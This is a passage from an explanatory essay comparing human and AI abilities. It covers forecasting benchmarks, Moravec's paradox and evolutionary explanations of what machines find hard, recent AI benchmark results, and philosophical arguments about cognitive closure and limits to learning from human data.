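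Metaculus also runs a better-controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, the bots were behind by an average of 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. On a yes-or-no question, being 1.25 points behind means giving about 1% less probability to what actually happened. A year earlier the bots were 20 points behind, or about 18% less probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in the next season the gap was only 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

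Other evidence of parity is weaker. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with people who were no longer taking part. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable.

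So far these results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has roughly matched trained teams and hasn't clearly beaten them. This may be because people are close to T, in which case the bots' scores should level off about where they are now. Or the bots may just be passing through the human level, in which case they will pull ahead. Two seasons of scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the bots' rapid improvement before those seasons is a reason not to assume that people are close to T.

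Prediction markets give mixed evidence. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the human or AI forecasters there had reliably beaten that price, as we would expect if little information remained to exploit. Yet a developer of the AI forecaster Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may have played a large part, but the return suggests that some prices were far from the best possible forecasts.

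The limit also differs between questions. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and no amount of intelligence will extend them very far with the measurements we have. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for elections or wars. The Cup covers only four months, and AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be tested properly over years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that it is still unclear how well AI forecasters can predict what would happen if a government adopted a given policy, which decision-makers often want to know.

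Forecasting oil prices and foreign elections is a modern task, at least when we describe it that narrowly, while persuasion is an old one. If evolution left AI little room to beat humans at old tasks and a lot of room at new ones, AI should be further ahead at forecasting than at persuasion. So far, it clearly beats experts at persuasion by text and roughly equals them at forecasting. Two tasks aren't enough to establish a pattern, and persuasion measured in points of agreement can't be compared directly with forecasting scores. But the difference is easier to explain by what improves performance at each task than by evolutionary history. Writing more claims in less time helps a persuader a great deal, while reading more news helps a forecaster only to the extent that the news contains clues about what will happen.

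## Whether evolutionary age predicts what machines find hard

Evolutionarily old tasks might take the longest to automate, even if machines can eventually beat people at them by a wide margin. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. Many AI researchers explain this difference by how long ago the abilities evolved, and some also use it to predict which work AI will take over next.

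### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make computers see when he noticed that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. He described this pattern in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). A decade later, he wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but nobody knew how to give a machine "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this Moravec's paradox.

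His explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience in how to survive, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. We see and move so well that we don't notice how difficult it is. Abstract thought feels difficult because we haven't mastered it yet, not because the problems are especially hard. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

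According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), people use tens of billions of neurons to do a long calculation at about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the same brain into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would be about a million times faster than an early computer.

The other part of Moravec's explanation was that computers were too slow. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain, starting from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light. The retina also detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching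 it would take 100 trillion. AI programs at the time typically ran on computers that could do 500 million. Multiplication takes so few instructions that even a slow computer does it quickly. On this account, old tasks are hard for machines partly because they take a lot of computation, and people evolved the equipment to do it.

### What the genome can store

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has published a more careful version of Moravec's evolutionary explanation. It first argues that age alone can't explain why a task is hard for machines, because basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than people do.

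To find out what else matters, Epoch AI asks what natural selection could have built into the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, which hold 100 terabytes if each stores one byte. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can carry two bits each, or 750 megabytes in all. (Epoch AI gives 400 megabytes, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The connections therefore hold more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, so selection can't have specified them one by one. Selection could only shape the brain's general layout, how it learns and some basic instincts.

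On this view, evolution is more like designing a neural network and its training method than like training the network, which is the usual comparison. The training itself takes place during a person's life. Epoch AI estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. People live for about a billion seconds by age 30, so growing up takes roughly 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations. The leading AI systems already use at least that much computation, and much more data. If they also learned as efficiently as brains do, they would be superhuman, so brains must have better algorithms for some tasks. Brains don't have better algorithms for every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no human can do.

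In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) starts from the same mismatch between genome and brain but argues for a very different conclusion, that most animal behaviour is inborn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their own parents dug. The genome can produce such behaviour without listing every connection, because a short set of rules can describe a large circuit.

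*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with artificial networks. The researchers took a network with about 600,000 connections that recognises handwritten digits, and trained a much smaller network to generate those connections. The small network played the role of the genome and had about one adjustable number for every 322 in the large one. The large network it produced recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a fully trained network. But when it was then trained to recognise clothes, it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random connections. The real genome would also have to compress the brain's wiring hundreds of times more than the small network compressed the large one.

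So a small genome rules out an inherited copy of the adult brain, but not inherited skills. Engineers who want to match a colt may need to reproduce some of its inborn wiring as well as its way of learning. But as Moravec pointed out, they can copy what one robot learns into all the others, whereas each animal has to learn for itself.

### Old and valuable

According to Epoch AI, selection has heavily optimised an ability only if the ability is old and being better at it made a large difference to reproduction. In the simple model of selection, an advantage of 1% over 1,000 generations has the same effect as one of 0.1% over 10,000 generations, since both multiply a variant's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With no advantage, the odds don't grow, however old the ability is.

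Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well when the others around it communicate badly. The general reasoning that separates us from chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have refined it much. Language is also recent, which would explain why engineers built fluent chatbots before robots that can look after a house.

These judgements depend on how broadly we describe each task. For example, working out what causes what is probably older than our species, though "general reasoning" sounds new. Epoch AI also assumes that better designs existed for selection to find, and acknowledges that extra time would otherwise have made no difference. Its main reason for this assumption is that AI still performs badly at some old tasks. This is partly circular, because the theory is supposed to explain that poor performance.

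### What variation reveals

Epoch AI proposes estimating how heavily selection has optimised an ability by comparing the best performers with the median person. Nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as average, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. Epoch AI thinks controlling our muscles is harder than talking, and talking is harder than chess. We tend to assume the reverse because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people are ahead of the rest. If Epoch AI is right, a large gap between the median and the best among equally trained people suggests that AI will master the task relatively early, though Epoch AI treats this as one signal among many.

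The blog Slate Star Codex describes an objection from Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people will vary in an ability even if selection strongly favours it. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but we can't tell from this how hard the machine was to design.

A simple model shows how far this objection goes. Suppose that n genes affect an ability, and that mutation breaks a copy of each gene with probability u per generation. Each broken copy lowers performance by a, and each unit of lost performance lowers the number of surviving children by a proportion b. Selection then removes broken copies at a rate of ab. Their frequency settles at u/(ab), where selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them. Each contributes about a² to the variation in performance, so the total variation is proportional to

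n × u/(ab) × a² = nua/b.

A larger b does reduce variation, as Epoch AI's measure requires. But variation also rises with the number of genes an ability depends on, and ten times as many genes raises it as much as selection a tenth as strong. Age doesn't appear in the formula, because variation stops changing once mutation and selection are in balance. Low variation may therefore be evidence that an ability is valuable or genetically simple, but it is poor evidence that the ability is old. High variation doesn't show that an ability is new either, since memory for faces varies widely and is probably old.

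Driving is another awkward case. Slate Star Codex points out that it mostly consists of recognising objects and moving around them, which our brains should be very well equipped to do. Yet self-driving cars spent years being better than the worst human drivers but worse than the best, so the range of human driving ability must be wide.

### Which work would AI take over first?

Epoch AI combines these ideas with the amount of training data available. It expects AI to automate tasks earlier if selection has done little to optimise them and if AI can train on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. It predicts that AI will relatively soon take over all or part of:

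- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research;
- software engineering;
- writing novels, composing music and making digital art, where audiences don't mind whether the artist is human;
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely.

In management, Epoch AI expects AI to make people much more productive without replacing them, because data is scarce and there are legal and social reasons to keep a human in charge. It expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate, since it demands dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but that alone doesn't protect them from automation, because their jobs don't require complex perception or movement.

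All of these predictions are about when AI will reach H, the best that an unaided human can do. They don't imply anything about A, the best that any AI system will ever do. For example, engineers took about four decades to build a chess program that could beat the world champion, but that delay didn't limit how good later programs became.

Moravec did not think human ability was a ceiling for machines. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared improving computers to a flood slowly rising over the whole landscape, and in 1998 he expected it to cover the peaks within about half a century. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), he had predicted that in less than fifty years a personal computer could be powerful enough to match or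 exceed the best-developed parts of human intelligence.

Moravec's shorter-term forecasts for robots were too optimistic. In 2000 he suggested that the first robots able to do almost any simple chore might arrive by 2010, but none did. Someone can correctly predict that a task will be among the last machines learn to do and still be badly wrong about when they will learn it.

### Narayanan's objections

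In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it describes which problems AI researchers find interesting.

Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, so nobody writes papers about it. Predicting hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, so few serious researchers work on them. Researchers focus mostly on tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, such as football, or the reverse, such as web search. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of these four groups. Across all 400, how hard a task is for people is uncorrelated with how hard it is for machines. If you leave out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 200 fit the paradox perfectly.

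This objection is strong against the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for us is easy for machines. It is weaker against Epoch AI, which says only that human difficulty is at best weakly related to machine difficulty, and bases its predictions on evolutionary history instead. But Epoch AI also chose its examples by hand, and people tend to remember the examples that puzzled AI researchers.

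Narayanan also doubts that machines could learn abstract reasoning without the older abilities beneath it. Moravec's examples of successful reasoning included STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that planned tasks such as stacking blocks. Such programs worked in small worlds with fixed rules but failed in the real world, where reasoning requires common sense. If common sense is hard for machines and most reasoning depends on it, then most reasoning should be hard for them too. Moravec agreed that reasoning rests on older abilities, so it is odd that he expected it to be easy to automate on its own.

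AI as Normal Technology suggests another, non-biological reason some tasks are harder for machines, which is the lack of feedback to learn from. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but a program that wrote millions of legal arguments would have no way to get them graded.

Narayanan worries that Moravec's paradox makes people complacent about robots. Object recognition was once a standard example of a task that evolution had made hard for machines, until performance rose sharply in 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s, but they needed graphics chips fast enough to use them. The same could happen in robotics. The episode supports Moravec's point about slow computers, but it makes the evolutionary age of vision look less important.

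### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs tasks chosen without regard to how well AI does at them. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, show how much the choice of tasks can matter. They gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five kinds, and estimated difficulty from how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within each kind, the puzzles that took people longer also tended to require more reasoning from the models, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. The results therefore count against the paradox when each kind of puzzle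 is analysed separately, but support it when all five are pooled.

Other results depend on the sample in the same way. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks using ordinary computer programs. The agents did badly on 76.3% of the tasks that people expected to be hard and 44.4% of those they expected to be easy, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts. But the agents still failed many easy tasks, and *OSWorld 2.0* attributes these failures to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen. *CogToM* (2026) tests whether language models understand other people's minds. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy roughly matched how often two human experts agreed on the answer. But the models scored below 30% on questions about perception, where the experts always agreed. *CogToM* cites the paradox to explain this, but most of its other questions fit the paradox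 poorly.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Epoch AI's ideas to a broader sample of more than 19,000 tasks from American jobs. Three language models rated each task on how much people vary at it, how much data exists, how hard the knowledge is to put into words, and whether brains have better algorithms for it. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as the least. These results resemble Epoch AI's predictions but don't test them, because the language models estimated human variation without measuring it and may have read about the paradox during training. The models' instructions also used software work as an example, which Schaal acknowledges may have influenced the ratings.

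The test would also need a rating of each task's evolutionary age. The raters should decide beforehand how broadly to describe the tasks, and shouldn't know how well AI does at them. People in the comparison should have had similar amounts of practice. Researchers would then have to separate the effect of age from the effects of training data, computing power and how easily a machine can check its own answers, for example by comparing old and modern tasks that are alike in these respects. If age matters, machines should reach the human level later on the old tasks. Tasks that no machine can yet do must stay in the sample, since dropping them would exclude the most informative cases.

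When a robot fails a physical task, the cause may be its body or the AI controlling it, so tests need a way to tell which. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a set of tests for robots, has some tasks that mainly require memory and reasoning, some that mainly require physical skill, and some that combine them. It makes each task harder in stages while keeping the goal the same. Another method is to let a person control the robot. In *RoboWits* (2026), which tests whether robots can improvise with everyday objects, people operating a simulated robot by remote control solved all 60 tasks they tried, so if an AI fails those tasks with the same robot, the robot's body isn't the cause.

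Nobody has run a test that meets all these conditions, but recent AI results can still show whether evolutionary age is a better explanation than the alternatives.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that even specialists find very hard. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best AI score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved.

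Research mathematics is a modern task by the test of age, and almost nobody learns it without years of teaching. The gap between the median person and the best is enormous. Epoch AI's theory therefore predicts early success, and machines did succeed. But the problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so developers can train models on similar problems and reward them whenever they are right. Mathematicians have also published a great deal for models to learn from. Easy checking and plentiful data explain the result at least as well as evolution does. (AI systems have also produced new mathematical results, which raise different questions about understanding.)

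The result counts against the strongest version of Narayanan's second objection, since GPT-6 Astra learned advanced mathematics without hands, eyes or a childhood. He could reply that mathematics is a closed domain, like chess, and that models may acquire some common sense from text.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, who heads the foundation that runs the test, said people can pick up a new skill from one or two examples, with only "a few evolutionary priors" to help them. In the foundation's internal trials before the test's 2025 preview, no AI completed a single level.

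People can solve all the games in the final version of ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, while the best AI at the time scored 0.5%. By July the best score was 30%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies.

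Playing video games is a modern task, but it can also be described as exploring unfamiliar surroundings, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years. The evolutionary theory would not lead us to expect AI to struggle with the games if they are a modern task that most people find easy, or to go from almost nothing to 62.7% within six months if they are an old one. Training probably explains more of this pattern. Early scores were low because the designers made the games unlike anything in existing data. But it is clear when a player has finished a level, so developers can build similar games and let models practise. The 37-point gap between the harnesses also suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in managing memory, which engineers could fix without improving the model.

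### Research without an answer key

Epoch AI's theory suggests that if AI can solve research-level mathematics problems, it should also be relatively good at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

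Two cases can't establish much about AI research as a whole, but they allow a comparison within one job. Writing experimental code and deciding what an experiment shows are both modern tasks, so evolutionary age can't explain why the agents did better at the first. A better explanation is that code is easier to check. A program that crashes gives immediate feedback, but an expert can take days to decide whether a result answers an interesting question, and experts may disagree. The agents may also have had more data to learn coding from, since the internet is full of working code, while researchers seldom write down which ideas they abandoned and why.

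Someone could defend the evolutionary explanation by arguing that good judgement relies on older abilities than programming does. But then scientific research would no longer be a clear example of a task humans did not evolve to solve, and Epoch AI's prediction that AI will automate the abstract parts of research early would lose much of its support.

### Household robots and children's vision

Robots' difficulty with housework is the best evidence for the evolutionary theory. Even chores that involve modern appliances depend on seeing, grasping and walking. Comparison with other animals shows that these abilities are very old, and small children start to develop them without lessons. Robots have lagged far behind chatbots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning team earned only about 26% of the available credit, even with partial credit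 for unfinished tasks. When the company 1X started taking orders for a home robot that year, it planned to let remote human operators guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Newer robots may well do better, but progress has been much slower than in mathematics.

A shortage of data is the obvious alternative explanation. The internet contains trillions of words but almost no records of how hard to grip a wet plate. Robot companies have to gather them by having people operate robots, one movement at a time. Feedback is also slow, because someone has to clear up when a robot drops a plate, and simulations don't reproduce things like wet cloth very accurately.

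Self-driving cars help distinguish the two explanations, since driving also depends on vision and movement. AI as Normal Technology describes them as already much safer than human drivers. Companies can record enormous amounts of ordinary driving, and a car mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to handle them. Machines can therefore succeed at a task that relies on evolutionarily old abilities when data is plentiful. But success didn't come quickly, since Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

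Results in vision are similarly mixed. Computers can match professional examiners at comparing faces, yet they have struggled with much simpler pictures. In January 2026, Liang Chen and colleagues released BabyVision, a test of 388 questions on tasks such as following a line through a tangle or finding the matching shape. Adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On a smaller set that children also answered, Gemini did worse than typical six-year-olds. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

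These visual abilities develop early without teaching, and other animals probably share them, so they count as old and the failures fit Moravec's claim well. Chen and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that the models lose details that are hard to express in words. A caption might say that a picture shows tangled string, but it won't give the path of each strand, so a model can see millions of captioned pictures and learn very little about following lines. The questions have definite answers, so developers can create more of them to train on. If scores then rise as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-3, lack of suitable training will look like a better explanation than the age of human vision.

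### Separating age from training

The table sorts some of these tasks by the age of the main abilities they require and by how easily a machine can learn them from data or feedback.

| | Plentiful data or easy checking | Scarce data and slow checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly old abilities | Matching faces, driving | Tidying an unfamiliar home |
| Mostly modern abilities | Chess, FrontierMath problems | Judging the results of open-ended research |

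Machines have reached or passed the level of skilled people on the tasks in the left-hand column and struggled with those in the right-hand one. If evolutionary age were the main influence, they should instead do well in the bottom row and badly in the top one. The order in which machines reached skilled human level doesn't follow age either, since algorithms matched face examiners by 2018, eight years before any system mastered FrontierMath Tier 4. But these are a handful of well-known tasks, the kind of sample Narayanan warns about, and BabyVision doesn't fit neatly into either column.

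Evolution might still explain why machines need so much data for old tasks. A child learns to pick up a cup after handling relatively few cups, perhaps because selection built useful assumptions into the brain. A machine without those assumptions can still learn the task from plentiful data, but it does worse when data is scarce. On this account, which is close to what Epoch AI proposes, age and data would be parts of a single explanation.

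To test that version, researchers should compare how much practice people and machines need, and check whether the human advantage is greater on old tasks than on new ones. The puzzles that came before ARC-AGI-3 give us reason to doubt that it is. To solve them, people infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to another grid, which foragers never had to do. Yet Scientific American quotes Kamradt as saying that people need only one or two examples, and that the human brain's way of learning is orders of magnitude more efficient than AI's. If he is right, people also quickly learn tasks they didn't evolve to solve, so the age of a task can't be the only reason for the human advantage.

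## Whether human limits of understanding pass on to AI

A dog can learn its way around a town, but it will never understand what an electron is. Human brains evolved too, so there may be questions people can never answer. Philosophers call this supposed limit cognitive closure. It would be more serious than our weakness at chess, because extra time, paper and practice wouldn't remove it. AI systems might share it, since people design them, train them on human writing and check their work.

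### The case that some questions are closed to us

In the 1970s Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which human minds can't solve. He has often compared us with rats. A rat can learn a complicated maze, but not one that requires turning at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks we must have similar limits, and that they come from what makes us good at learning. On his account, children pick up language quickly because they are born expecting certain kinds of grammar, and these expectations would make it harder for them to learn a language with a different kind.

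Fodor called a mind epistemically bounded if its own structure prevents it from having some thoughts. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that it is hard to see how any mind could avoid this, because a mind can consider only the hypotheses it is able to express. His argument doesn't depend on evolution, so it also applies to AI, but an AI structured differently from a human mind could have different bounds.

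The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known definition of cognitive closure in 1989. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to it. McGinn argued that some ordinary natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we can never form a concept of that property. He later argued that free will, the self and several other old philosophical puzzles are also beyond our understanding. He suggested that we understand things by working out how simple parts combine according to laws, and that this method fails for all of these problems.

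A limit on what people can find out counts as closure only if it comes from the mind itself, so that people would fall short of the best possible answer even with unlimited time. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but an alien with a much better mind couldn't either.

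The biologist Richard Dawkins connected the limits of our understanding more directly to ancestral tasks. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), he wrote that our brains evolved for hunting, gathering, mating and raising children, among medium-sized things that move at moderate speeds. He later used this to explain why people find quantum physics and relativity so strange. But he doesn't conclude that such subjects are beyond our understanding, and has wondered whether people could train themselves to find them natural.

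Evolution gives us a reason to expect some limits on human understanding, but it doesn't show which questions are beyond us. Nobody can give an example of such a question together with its answer, since knowing the answer would show that the question wasn't beyond us. A long failure to answer a question isn't good evidence either, since mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem.

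### Wrong ideas about moving balls

The psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues found that many people have false beliefs about even simple kinds of motion. In a 1980 study, they showed students a drawing of a spiral tube lying flat and asked what path a ball would take after rolling out of it. The ball would roll in a straight line, but 51% of the students drew a curve. When the researchers asked about a ball whirling on a string that snaps, 30% drew a curve. Some of these students had taken physics courses. Many thought the ball had picked up a tendency to curve that would gradually run out, much as in the medieval theory of impetus.

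In a later experiment, students tried to drop a golf ball on a target while walking past it. About half let go directly above the target, which is too late, because a dropped ball keeps moving forwards at walking speed. If someone walking at 1.5 metres per second drops the ball from one metre above the target, it falls for about 0.45 seconds and lands almost 70 centimetres too far forward.

These balls are medium-sized and slow, so our intuitions can fail even in the conditions that Dawkins thinks our brains evolved for. This may be because selection favoured the ability to handle objects rather than to describe how they move. People who draw the wrong path can usually still catch a ball.

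The mistakes may also come from experience. In 1983 McCloskey and colleagues traced to an illusion the belief that an object dropped by someone walking falls straight down. The object stays roughly beneath the person's hand as it falls, so it seems to fall vertically. Mary Kaiser and colleagues found in 1986 that people did better when asked about water coming out of a curved hose, which most of them had seen.

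Whatever their cause, these errors don't show that anything is beyond human understanding. People discovered the correct laws in the seventeenth century, and teenagers now learn them at school. An intuition would support cognitive closure only if it misled us in a way that nobody could ever correct.

### Predicting, calculating and picturing

Vlerick and Boudry distinguish two senses of "understanding". In the first, people understand the world if they have an accurate theory of how it works, even if the theory feels absurd to them. In the second, people understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them, even if it is false. In this second sense, ancient astronomers understood perfectly well a system in which the Sun goes round the Earth.

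Quantum physics shows how far apart these can be. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. The wavelengths in nanometres are

364.56 × n² / (n² − 4),

where n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 3, this gives 656 nanometres, which is a red line. The formula also predicted lines that Balmer didn't know anyone had observed, but he had no idea why it worked. So people could predict this light before they had a theory of it.

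In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published an equation from which physicists can calculate the same colours and much else. But people can calculate a result without being able to picture what is happening. Suppose electrons can reach a screen through either of two slits, and 100 a minute arrive at a certain spot when only one slit is open, whichever one it is. With both open, we would expect 200. In quantum physics, we instead add numbers called amplitudes, one for each slit, and square the total. Each amplitude here is of size 10, since 10² = 100, so the result is (10 + 10)² = 400 where the amplitudes reinforce each other and (10 − 10)² = 0 where they cancel. Opening a second slit can therefore stop electrons from arriving at some spots, which nobody finds natural even though the arithmetic is easy.

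Physicists also disagree about what quantum mechanics tells us about reality. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,100 physicists by the journal *Nature*, the most popular interpretation got only 36% support. They all use the same equations, and their disagreement doesn't stop them from designing lasers and computer chips.

Some calculations are too large for both humans and ordinary computers. A full quantum description of 300 particles that can each be in two states takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. People can therefore know the right equation and be unable to work out what it predicts, but this limit isn't specific to evolved brains.

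Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses the two kinds of understanding. He describes consciousness as bewildering and bizarre, which at most shows that a true theory of it would never make intuitive sense to us. It doesn't follow that scientists could never find the theory. Vlerick and Boudry also note that intuitions change. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill.

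This is a good reply to McGinn, and Vlerick and Boudry don't claim that it rules out closure altogether. But the quantum example favours their case. Physicists accepted a theory they couldn't picture because precise experiments kept confirming it. Nobody can measure consciousness the way Balmer's contemporaries measured light, so people might never seriously consider a true theory of it that struck them as absurd.

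### Humans as universal explainers

David Deutsch rejects cognitive closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning that we can in principle understand any explanation that any being could. Like Hassabis, he starts from the idea that brains can in principle compute anything that a computer can. He thinks that understanding is a kind of computation, and that a person with help from paper or machines could therefore do the computation needed to understand any particular theory.

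He also argues that believing in things we could never explain is like believing in the supernatural. If part of the world were beyond explanation and affected the rest, we couldn't fully explain the rest either.

Deutsch thinks creativity spread because it helped people copy one another's customs accurately, not because it helped them do science. Copying a custom accurately requires guessing what the other person is trying to do. On his account, creativity turned out to have no limit, much as a small change to a system of numerals can let people write every number instead of just the small ones.

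If Deutsch is right, there is no limit to what humans can understand. The same argument implies that an AI, even if it thought faster and remembered more than we do, could never have an explanation that we couldn't follow with enough time and help. Anyone who uses Deutsch's argument to defend human intelligence therefore can't also say that a superintelligent AI would differ from us in kind, as we differ from ants.

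The weakest step is the inference from running a program to understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. The man carries out the right computation but doesn't understand the answers. Some of Searle's critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man still doesn't understand it.

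A large enough difference in speed and memory can also be as hard to overcome as a difference in kind. Suppose a theory makes sense only to someone who sees how 1,000 facts bear on one another. Those facts form 499,500 pairs. Someone who spent a minute on each pair, eight hours a day, would need nearly three years to go through them all and would have forgotten most by the end. Deutsch could correctly say that nothing forbids a person from understanding the theory, but that might make no practical difference.

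### Learning from human writing

McGinn defines closure relative to a type of mind. A monkey can understand things that a rat can't, and a machine might understand things that we can't. So even if some questions are closed to humans, AI would share the limit only if something passed it on. Training on text that humans wrote is the most obvious way this could happen.

The online essay *Limits to Learning* argues that data limits every kind of intelligence. It asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years. It claims that humans pulled ahead of other animals through cultural learning, and that an individual human brain is hardly more intelligent than a chimpanzee's. On this view, someone who has absorbed their culture can usually add only a little to it, and only by trying things that mostly fail. An AI that had learned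 everything people know would be in the same position.

It supports this with scaling laws, which describe how the errors of language models fall as developers make the models larger and train them on more text. A common form is

error = c + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ,

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Making N ten times larger roughly halves the second term, but even an infinitely large model would still have the third. Only more data can reduce that.

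The formula is a good reason to expect diminishing returns from size alone. But it measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from matching the abilities of the people who wrote it. In 2023 Yudkowsky gave the example of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply primes, but a model that predicted the factors would have to factorise each number, which is much harder. Models can also learn from measurements that nobody understands yet, as AlphaFold did from the shapes of proteins.

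AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest case of a machine learning without human examples. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it began by making random moves against itself. The version DeepMind described in 2018 played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the best chess engines of the time, winning 155 and losing six. Volunteers soon built an open-source version, Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020, and chess engines have continued to improve.

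Learning without people didn't remove every weakness. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that had learned mainly by playing itself and could beat any professional. His plan, which another program had found, was to slowly surround a group of KataGo's stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board. Most people would have noticed the danger, so KataGo had not inherited this weakness from humans.

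*Limits to Learning* accepts that self-play gave DeepMind's Go program almost unlimited data, but argues that this worked only because games are simulations by design. The argument holds for much of science. But missing measurements limit people just as much, as with Kelly's point about colliders, so they don't keep AI at the human level.

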